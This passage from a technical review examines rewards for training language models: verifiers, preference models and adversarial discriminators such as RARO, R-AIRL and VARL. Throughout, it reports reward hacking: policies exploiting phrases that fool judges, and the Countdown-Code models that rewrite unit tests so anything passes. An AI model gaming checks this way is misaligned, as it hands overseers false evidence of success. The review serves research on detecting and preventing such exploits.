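| How a policy can exploit it | Features that the discriminator currently misjudges | Formats or phrases that make a wrong answer pass | Length, flattery and a confident tone |

A fixed score makes training simpler, but an exploit keeps working until somebody repairs the reward. A discriminator that continues training can learn to reject the exploit. Preference models can score unusual text very inaccurately. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a top-ranked reward model scored nonsense above GPT-5's answers.

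### How often are verifiers wrong?

Verifiers make more errors than the table shows. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. On average, they accept 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% on general science questions. Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. In one audit, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Language models used as judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers, and some approve an answer consisting only of a colon.

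Random errors do fairly little harm. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones, regardless of what they contain. A wrong answer then earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In general, the difference is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only the difference matters. The policy still learns in the right direction if J is positive, though more slowly, but it learns to give wrong answers if J is negative. With a KL penalty, a lower J also reduces final accuracy. In the three-answer example, a J of 0.7 gives 80% correct answers instead of 88%.

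Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random errors in the reward affect training on small Python tasks. They reversed the test results for all eight answers to a problem at once, in up to 20% of cases. The policy's average test score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached with correct rewards, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Reversing the results of individual answers in only 10% of cases lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. When a language model predicted the test results, the best score was 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter one, each from a single run.

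Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to write something that looked like Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and according to Gupta and Joshi its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct verifier. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how accurate answers containing each word were at the start, and how common they were.

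A verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to how much it harmed the policy trained on it. One faulty verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the true value. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer errors at the start, but the policy trained on it did worse. False negatives mostly delayed learning. When a verifier rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

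Policies also exploit errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment with a language model as the judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on known exploits prevented the collapses, much as retraining does for a discriminator. A new search still found phrases that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9 to 31% of the time.

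### Does a more accurate verifier train a better model?

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues tested this on medical, legal and financial questions that have no single correct answer. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response. A language model checked each criterion, and the weighted total was the reward. These rewards fall between those of a verifier and a preference model, because the criteria can cover style as well as correctness.

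The team screened 52 models as verifiers and selected 12 to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Three much more expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, provided the reference judgements and scored the trained models.

Agreement with the reference judges helped identify very weak verifiers but did not reliably identify the best ones. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76 out of 1 for agreement. Training with Gemma gave one of the best results, but training Qwen3 8B on its own judgements made it worse. The weakest verifier, with an agreement score of 0.54, still improved the 8-billion-parameter model on these questions but made the smallest model much worse.

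Cheap verifiers generally did well. Gemma 4 26B cost about $0.45 per 1,000 medical questions, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, and models trained with it scored on average 1 point below the best result in each comparison. An even cheaper selection came within 2.7 points on average but lost 6.2 points on the full set of medical questions. The team picked Gemma after seeing the results, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. They had human reference scores only for a small spot check and did not test for exploitable errors. The study shows that ordinary disagreement with a strong judge is often tolerable, but it can't rule out the kind of collapse that Egashira and colleagues produced.

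Accuracy can rise even when the reward is uninformative. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a standard mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result is a reason to check verifier experiments on other models and newer problems.

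### Putting judgements into the reference data

A discriminator's labels record only where an answer came from, but whoever builds the reference data chooses which answers go into it. Suppose a verifier first removes every wrong answer from the reference data in the example. The remaining answers are 80% B and 20% C, and training against a perfect discriminator would lead the generator to exactly those shares. A generator trained on a verifier's reward approaches the same distribution, the filtered model, as β goes to zero.

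Human preferences can also shape a model by selecting its training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a model that is repeatedly retrained on those of its own outputs that people pick as favourites. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, each round raises the expected reward, and the variance of the reward eventually vanishes.

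The three-answer example shows how close this comes to training on a preference model. If people pick one answer from each large batch, an answer's share of the picks is proportional to its old share times e^r. With the invented scores, the picks are 55% A, 27% B and 18% C. If a generator matches these shares and then goes through a second round of picking, it ends at 54% A, 16% B and 30% C, the same result as training on the preference model with β = 0.5. Training against a perfect discriminator would have produced this result without a preference score. The generator would also have learned people's preference for the wrong answer.

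A real discriminator can reward the effects of human judgement only if it can detect them in the text. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator rewarded edits for being small, like human edits, but not for being correct.

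## Can a discriminator replace a verifier for language models?

Many tasks have plenty of expert answers but no automatic way to check a new one. If a discriminator trained on those answers could replace a verifier, developers could use reinforcement learning on such tasks too. Researchers have tested this mainly on mathematics and exam questions, where they can compare the discriminator's reward directly with the verifier's. In the two studies that made this comparison, training with the verifier always produced the more accurate model, sometimes by less than two percentage points.

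### Imitation learning and early text GANs

The idea of using a discriminator's score as a reward comes from imitation learning. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach in that field, infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, called this indirect and potentially slow. They used an analogy with GANs to derive a more direct method, in which a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's and the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. This method imitated complex behaviour much better than earlier methods that also worked without a model of the environment.

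SeqGAN applied the same idea to text a few months later, and many variants followed. Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on artificial text from a fixed random network, the oracle, and measured how probable the oracle found the generated texts. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) that a generator could do very well on this test by repeating one highly probable text. To demonstrate the problem, they took an ordinary language model trained by maximum likelihood and lowered its sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier.

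| Generator | Negative log probability under the oracle (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Best GAN variant listed | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 0.001 the model writes the same text every time, so its winning score is worthless. Caccia and colleagues therefore compared generators across a range of temperatures, measuring both quality and variety. Models trained with maximum likelihood produced better text than the GANs at every level of variety, even though the researchers gave their own text GAN six times as many tuning runs. The GANs' apparent gains in quality came with a sharp drop in variety as soon as adversarial training began. The best GANs used low learning rates and long pretraining, so they probably stayed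 close to the maximum-likelihood model they started from. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap considerably, but its generator's text was still less consistent over short stretches than a maximum-likelihood model's.

The generator now starts as a language model that already writes sensible answers, so some of its samples are worth reinforcing. Researchers also now mostly judge one answer per question, so a generator isn't penalised for giving the same good answer every time.

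### Imitating GPT-5-Chat

Chi and colleagues compared their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), with plain SFT on the same GPT-5-Chat answers. GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated both that answer and the student's. A score of 50 means the student's answer was rated as good as GPT-4o's. The table gives scores on the main test set, where the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7.

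| Student | Before training | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also beat SFT on three test sets with other kinds of prompts. On one of them, SFT lowered the largest student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. Human annotators preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons, and preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time. The SFT student shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower, so copying the teacher's phrasing did not produce better answers.

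Caccia and colleagues' criticism could apply here too. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, GAD concentrated on a few of the teacher's outputs while SFT spread over all of them, so GAD might score higher simply because its answers are less random. Ma and colleagues reran both methods and had each student always write its most probable next token, which removes the randomness. GAD still averaged higher with all three AI judges, by 0.1 to 1.9 points for a Qwen student and by 1.1 to 2.4 points for a Llama student. Less randomness therefore can't explain the whole gain, although the gain for Qwen was almost zero with one judge.

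These results show that a discriminator can improve on SFT for imitating a chatbot. They provide little evidence about whether it can replace a verifier, because the judges gave one overall rating that combined accuracy with helpfulness, relevance and detail. The largest student's answers were also more than a third longer after GAD than after SFT, and AI judges may favour longer answers.

### How RARO works

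*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tests a discriminator on tasks with right and wrong answers. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), trains a model to reason before it answers, using only questions and expert answers. Maximum likelihood is impractical here because the data don't include the expert's reasoning. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are too many to add up.

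RARO instead learns a reward from the expert answers. One language model plays two roles, the policy and a critic, which is the discriminator. For the mathematics tasks, a training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes 16 attempts at a question, each with reasoning followed by an answer.
2. The critic receives the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, without being told which is which. It doesn't see the policy's reasoning. It reasons about the two answers and then chooses one of them or declares a tie.
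3. The policy earns 1 if the critic chooses the policy's answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 if it chooses the expert's.
4. The critic earns 1 for choosing the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for choosing the policy's. Half of its training pairs come from a replay buffer of earlier policy answers.
5. A version of GRPO updates the shared model on the outputs from both roles.

Cai and colleagues use maximum likelihood to derive a simpler version, in which the critic labels one answer at a time as "expert" or "policy". This version was unstable, so they added the comparison of two answers and the tie rewards, which the derivation doesn't cover.

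The tie rewards matter because they make the policy's reward for a correct answer steadier. If the policy gives exactly the expert's answer, the critic can only guess which is which, for an average reward of 0.5, so it does better to declare a tie and get 0.55. The policy then gets 0.6 each time, instead of 1 or 0 at random.

If the two answers differ, the critic should choose one only when its chance of being right is above 55%. A critic that is right 80% of the time gives the policy's wrong answers an average reward of 0.2, well below the 0.6 for a match. But a critic that can't get above 55% maximises its own reward by always declaring a tie. Every answer then gets 0.6, so the policy learns nothing.

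### RARO's results

Cai and colleagues used two mathematics tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. DeepMath contains about 103,000 varied problems with known final answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5 models. The "best alternative" column gives the best method other than RARO that doesn't use a verifier.

| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | Best alternative | RARO | RLVR |
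|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO achieved 94% of RLVR's improvement on Countdown and 55 to 60% on DeepMath. A likely reason for the difference is that the critic can check a Countdown answer with a few lines of arithmetic, but often has to solve a DeepMath problem to judge an answer to it.

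The critic's tie rate settled at about 70%, yet the smallest DeepMath model ended with only 41.3% accuracy on test problems. Unless the policy was far more accurate in training, many of those ties must have involved wrong answers that the critic missed, and these earned the same 0.6 reward as correct ones.

RARO needed at least as much data as RLVR in these experiments. On DeepMath, it used the same known answers that a verifier uses. On Countdown, it used expert answers, although a short program can check solutions without them. Each training step also took 15 to 32% longer than with RLVR, and RARO needed more steps on Countdown. The mathematics experiments test whether a critic can replace a verifier, but RARO is meant for tasks that have no verifier.

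Poetry is such a task. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each one. On 256 test prompts, GPT-5 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's poem better than the original 25.0% of the time after RARO and 5.9% after SFT. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.8% and 2.3%.

That is a large improvement, but GPT-5 was the only judge. RARO's critic is also a language model, instructed to compare two poems as an expert would, so the policy may partly have learned to write poems that language models rate highly. Training was less stable than on mathematics, and the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated.

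### What the ablations can show

Cai and colleagues removed parts of RARO one at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic doesn't reason before judging | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

Without reasoning, the critic ended up declaring a tie every time, as we would expect from the tie rewards if it couldn't tell which answer was right. Without the replay buffer, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten, and training began to oscillate widely after about 300 steps. This critic also eventually declared only ties.

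The smaller differences are less informative. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 2.7 points if their errors are independent. All five changes lowered accuracy, so the parts probably help, but their order of importance is uncertain.

The critic that is given one answer at a time has only two labels, "expert" and "policy", so it lacks the tie option as well as the second answer. It is fairer to compare it with the version that is given two answers but has no tie option. Their accuracies are 36.9% and 38.6%, a 1.7-point difference that could easily be chance.

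### Changing the labels

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the critic's labels instead. They argue that if every expert text counts as positive and every policy text as negative, the critic learns to recognise style instead of good reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, also uses the expert's written reasoning, and it sorts the training texts differently:

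- The positive examples are the expert's texts and any policy text that reaches the same final answer as the expert.
- The negative examples are policy texts that reach a different answer and expert texts with deliberate errors.

Both classes now contain policy text and expert text, so recognising the writer no longer reveals the label. For school mathematics, a program makes the errors by flipping arithmetic signs, altering numbers or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For the other tasks, a ChatGPT model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option.

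The critic reads one text at a time and can score it only at the last token (sparse), at every fifteenth token (interval) or at every token (dense). The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason).

| Task | Model | SFT | Sparse | Dense | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
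| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

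Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine settings when they chose the best scoring scheme for each. The sparse reward alone also beat SFT in seven, so the count doesn't depend on that choice. The gain is about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K, but on the other tasks the sparse reward never gains more than 1.7 points, which is less than the margin of error. Llama got worse on both of those tasks.

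Dense rewards sometimes failed badly. The worst case was Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where accuracy ended more than 30 points below SFT. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to noise from classifying every token. The labels also contribute, because every token of a text with a wrong answer is labelled negative, including the correct steps before the first mistake.

With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, relabelling by comparing answers raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between a text's reward and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the deliberate errors left accuracy at 56 to 58%, but it made the critic better at picking the best of several answers.

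### Is R-AIRL's critic still a discriminator?

R-AIRL's discriminator isn't one in the original sense, because its labels no longer record where a text came from. Suppose the expert's answer to a problem is 12 and the policy also answers 12 in 90% of its attempts. An ideal discriminator that sees only the final answers gives 12 a score of 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.53, and the score falls towards 0.5 as the policy improves. With R-AIRL's labels, leaving out the deliberate errors, the ideal score is always 1 for 12 and 0 for any other answer. The discriminator therefore no longer estimates a density ratio and only checks each answer against a known one.

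To make its labels, R-AIRL needs a program that compares the policy's final answer with the expert's. A verifier for these tasks makes the same comparison, although Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as working without an external verifier. Using the comparison directly as the reward gave higher accuracy than R-AIRL in all nine settings. R-AIRL in this form also can't be used for poetry, because poems have no final answers to compare.

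Even a critic that is a poor reward to train on can be good at ranking finished answers, which makes it useful when nobody knows the correct one. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from each trained policy and kept the one with the highest reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the dense critic that had failed badly in training with Qwen2.5-7B. That critic also located a planted error to within one token 47.6% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

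### Does it help to see a correct answer?

These results may differ because a critic shown a correct answer can check the policy's answer against it, while a critic shown only the policy's answer has to judge by appearance. This would explain why RARO improved accuracy and Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing discriminator, which scored each program alone, did not.

GAD does not provide further support, because its discriminator reads each answer separately and never compares the student's answer with the teacher's. The answers are paired only in the loss. This pairing did help, as a 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with the paired loss, 47.9 with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and 47.5 with SFT. But Ma and colleagues' theorem implies that the discriminator's ideal scores are the same under both losses, apart from a constant for each prompt that GRPO subtracts. The paired loss probably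 helps by making the discriminator easier to train.

RARO's critic sees both the expert's answer and the model's, but isn't told which is which. It can easily recognise when the two agree, but when they differ, it has to work out which is right. Without reasoning, it failed to do this even though it had the expert's answer.

The critic can also judge correctness when no expert answer is present. Cai and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which the policy wrote 16 answers to a DeepMath problem and the critic repeatedly chose the better of two. This raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%, while choosing at random would have left it unchanged. R-AIRL's critic, which reads a single text, also learned to recognise correct answers once it had suitable labels. RARO also beat SFT on poetry, where there is no correct answer to recognise.

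A better explanation may be that a critic rewards correctness when it can judge correctness and has no easier way to tell the two sources apart. RARO's critic reasons before it decides, and for mathematics it is instructed to pick the correct answer, although its reward depends on picking the expert's. It receives only the final answers, and an answer such as "π" has almost no style to recognise. The bug-fixing discriminator received whole programs, and the size of the edit was an easy clue. R-AIRL weakened such clues by putting text from both writers on both sides of the comparison.

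This account fits all the results, but it was formed after they were known, and the studies differ in their models, tasks and training methods. Repeating the bug-fixing experiment with a critic that reasons, once with access to the human repair and once without, would test the two explanations against each other.

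## What happens when a verifier and a discriminator are combined?

A verifier doesn't constrain style, and a discriminator can reward outputs that resemble human work even when they are incorrect. Damani and colleagues combined the two in VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) and compared it with training on each reward alone. On two tasks, VARL roughly matched verifier-only training and kept the outputs much closer to human ones. On a third task, where the policy could exploit the verifier, VARL did far better than verifier-only training.

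### Multiplying the two rewards

In VARL, an output that fails the verifier earns 0, and one that passes earns the discriminator's score. In the three-answer example, the wrong answer A earns nothing, and the policy shifts probability between the two correct answers until they score the same. With an ideal discriminator, this happens at 80% B and 20% C, which is their ratio in the reference data. A verifier alone would accept any mixture of B and C, and a discriminator alone would lead the policy to produce A half the time.

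A failing output gets a reward of 0 whatever its discriminator score, so Damani and colleagues train the discriminator only on outputs that pass. This also makes the scores more useful. Suppose 90% of human bug fixes are small edits and 10% are complete rewrites, while the policy's outputs are 30% small edits that pass, 20% rewrites that pass and 50% small edits that fail. If the discriminator can distinguish fixes only by size and trains on all the policy's outputs, its best scores are 0.53 for small edits and 0.33 for rewrites. If it trains only on the passing outputs, they are 0.60 and 0.20, which gives the policy about twice the incentive to make small edits.

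Damani and colleagues write the expected reward as the pass rate times the policy's average discriminator score over all outputs, but the average should cover only the passing ones. In the example, the expected reward is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.22, which equals the pass rate of 0.5 times the passing outputs' average score of 0.44. Using the average over all outputs, 0.52, would give 0.26. The error doesn't affect training, because the program computes the reward separately for each output. But it does affect the theory, which, once corrected, implies that VARL pulls only the passing outputs towards the reference data.

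If the discriminator became nearly perfect, multiplication would make the verifier's signal disappear along with the discriminator's, because outputs that pass the verifier would earn almost 0, like those that fail. Damani and colleagues use GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so nothing would scale the small remaining differences back up. They therefore pause the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the newest outputs reaches 80%.

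### Choosing what the discriminator receives

VARL passes each output through a feature map, a function that selects or summarises what the discriminator receives. For bug fixes, the map removes the model's reasoning and keeps the program. For stories, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, writes a short description of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the discriminator receives only that description.

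When the discriminator received the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length. Story length then fluctuated widely during training, and the reward from the verifier stayed lower. Using a summary removes this shortcut but also limits what the discriminator can correct. For example, a policy could use the same phrase in every story without losing reward, as long as the phrase never affected the summary.

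### Fixing bugs without rewriting the program

The bug-fixing data consist of 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each with unit tests and a human repair. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 500 further programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as verifier-only training (RLVR) did, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. The RLVR model tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator's reward alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

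One faulty program stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and used the wrong symbol for powers. The SFT model corrected only the symbol, while the VARL model corrected both mistakes and changed nothing else. The RLVR model rewrote the whole program, but the new version was still wrong.

Edit size is easy to measure, so a developer could also subtract a penalty for large edits from the verifier's reward. Damani and colleagues don't include this simpler method in their comparisons. The case for a discriminator is stronger for outputs such as stories, where nobody can write down what makes them look human.

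### Writing stories for a model judge

No program can check whether a story is good, so the "verifier" in the story task was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which chose between the model's story and a human one written for the same prompt, taken from a Reddit writing forum. For the final evaluation, Damani and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, with a different prompt. In that evaluation, VARL raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against human stories from 2% to 22%. RLVR's win rate was slightly higher, but its stories were much more alike. More than half of RLVR's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods.

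Evaluating with a separate judge is a sensible precaution. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini checking the answers. The reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while the reward from a more reliable panel rose much less and levelled off.

The evidence that VARL's stories resemble human ones is less independent. GPT-5.5 also sorted the stories into categories such as tone, plot structure and originality, and Damani and colleagues compared how often each category occurred in VARL's stories and in human ones. The summaries given to VARL's discriminator covered many of the same qualities, so VARL's stories may differ from human ones in ways that neither the summaries nor the categories capture. A 22% win rate also means that the judge still preferred the human story nearly four times out of five.

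### A verifier that the policy can cheat

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model can cheat and researchers can detect the cheating exactly. The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. It receives a solution file to fill in and a test file that checks the solution, and it returns both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem or by changing the test so that anything passes. Researchers can tell which it did by running the solution against the original test.

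Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on this task with 15,000 reference solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 10% of which were cheats. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the model was trained on the original test, which it couldn't alter. The model cheated in only about 1% of its outputs, compared with more than 96% when SFT was followed by RLVR. SFT alone and the discriminator's reward alone each led to little cheating, but also to little improvement in accuracy.

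Cheating by the VARL model rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had produced the output. The table shows the scores of an ideal discriminator that could judge only whether an output cheats.

| Reference solutions that cheat | Passing outputs that cheat | Score for cheating | Score for an honest solution |
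|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With 10% of the reference solutions cheating, an ideal discriminator would at first reward cheating more than honest work, while cheating was still rare in the model's outputs. This fits both the rise and the fall in cheating. But training would settle with 10% of passing outputs cheating, well above the rate VARL reached.

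Training the discriminator on old outputs probably explains part of the difference. Half of its generated examples are sampled at random from all the passing outputs so far, so cheats from the earlier burst stay in its training data. If 20% of the generated examples cheat, an ideal discriminator scores cheating solutions 0.33 and honest ones 0.53, even if the current policy hardly ever cheats. The low rate of cheating is a good result, but it may depend on this reuse of old outputs, and another run might settle at a different rate.

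### Why a KL penalty did not stop the cheating

A simpler way to preserve the style of the reference data is to start from the SFT model and add the usual KL penalty. Damani and colleagues tried this with RLVR, setting the penalty's weight β to 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Cheating stayed above 96% at all three values. In the story task, the strongest penalty limited the gain in win rate, and the stories were still less human-like than VARL's.

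They explain that the penalty works token by token, while a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The penalty is therefore weak. Suppose the SFT model cheats in 10% of its answers. A policy that always cheated, in the same ways, would have a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from that model. With β = 0.01, the penalty would be only 0.023, while the reward for passing the test is 1. Even if the SFT model cheated in only one of a thousand answers, the penalty would be 0.07.

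### Adding the rewards instead

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's score to the verifier's reward. This made little difference in bug fixing, but in Countdown-Code it made cheating worthwhile again. Suppose an honest attempt passes 20% of the time and gets 0.5 from the discriminator, while cheating always passes and gets 0.05. Adding the rewards gives an average of 0.7 for an honest attempt and 1.05 for cheating, whereas multiplying them gives 0.10 for an honest attempt and 0.05 for cheating.

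Adding the two scores can also reward a failing output for looking right. *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an answer one point for being correct and one for resembling a larger model's answers. A wrong answer in the larger model's style therefore earns as much as a correct answer in a different style. The paper calls the correctness reward essential because the discriminator mainly captures style.

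Multiplying the two scores has the opposite drawback, because a correct answer unlike anything in the reference data gets almost no reward. If the policy found a better kind of solution than the human one, training would do little to reinforce it.

### If most of the reference solutions cheated

VARL's protection against cheating depends on most of the reference solutions being honest. As the last row of the table shows, if 90% of them cheated and the policy was still mostly honest, a cheating solution would earn nine times the reward of an honest one. The verifier accepts both kinds, so it would not counteract this, and training against an ideal discriminator would push the share of passing outputs that cheat towards 90%. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with VARL.

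A verifier-only experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives some idea of how badly such a run could go. It started with a model whose accepted answers were already wrong 56% of the time. Further training raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. A discriminator trained on mostly cheating examples would add to the pressure to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

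Much smaller amounts of cheating can cause trouble when the examples are used for SFT. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on Countdown-Code with RLVR, and only two learned to cheat. They then repeated the training on the other models, but first gave them SFT on o4-mini's solutions, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. Some of these models ended up cheating nearly all the time, although one 8-billion-parameter Llama model still did not. Some of the cheating that VARL suppressed may therefore have come from the earlier SFT stage, but not all of it, because Damani and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model was one of the two that learned to cheat without SFT.

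Khalifa and colleagues got their best result by removing every cheating example before SFT. A 7-billion-parameter model then hardly cheated during RLVR and solved about 78% of the problems. A penalty for altering the files also worked, and it needs only a program that compares the returned files with the originals. Instructions not to alter the tests reduced cheating, but the stricter version of those instructions stopped the model from solving any problems.

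For Countdown-Code, these simple remedies may be all a developer needs. A discriminator would be more valuable against exploits that nobody has anticipated, since it doesn't need a list of them. Patching a verifier by hand can also have unpredictable results. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that two patches that removed the same number of errors could lead to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Countdown-Code doesn't test how well a discriminator handles less obvious exploits, because changing a test file is easy to detect.

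### Does a strong discriminator still need the verifier?

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) compared the same three kinds of reward and also varied the discriminator's size. In the table, a "small" discriminator is the same size as the generator, and a "large" one is 4 to 19 times as big. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for Countdown-Code, which also gives partial credit for readable answers that fail.

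| Task | Verifier | Verifier × small discriminator | Small discriminator | Large discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8 | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 |
| Countdown-Code | 85.8 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Deriving molecular formulas | 67.9 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

RARO and R-AIRL trained models against a critic, but those models had always been less accurate than models trained with a verifier. Here, training with a large discriminator matched training with the verifier on two tasks and beat it on the third. Bou and colleagues suggest that the discriminator helps with difficult problems because it can rank wrong answers, while a verifier gives no signal when every answer in a group fails. Ranking wrong answers can't explain why multiplying the two rewards also helped with molecular formulas, because the product is zero for every failing answer. Plain SFT scored highest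 on that task, at 94.5%.

The discriminators had several advantages. Bou and colleagues trained the discriminator-only versions longer because those versions first have to learn the reward. The discriminator's prompt for multiplication specified that reference answers were exact products. Its prompt for Countdown-Code listed the rules for a valid solution and indicated whether the model had changed the test file. A program had also removed every invalid reference solution. With these clean examples, the models did little cheating.

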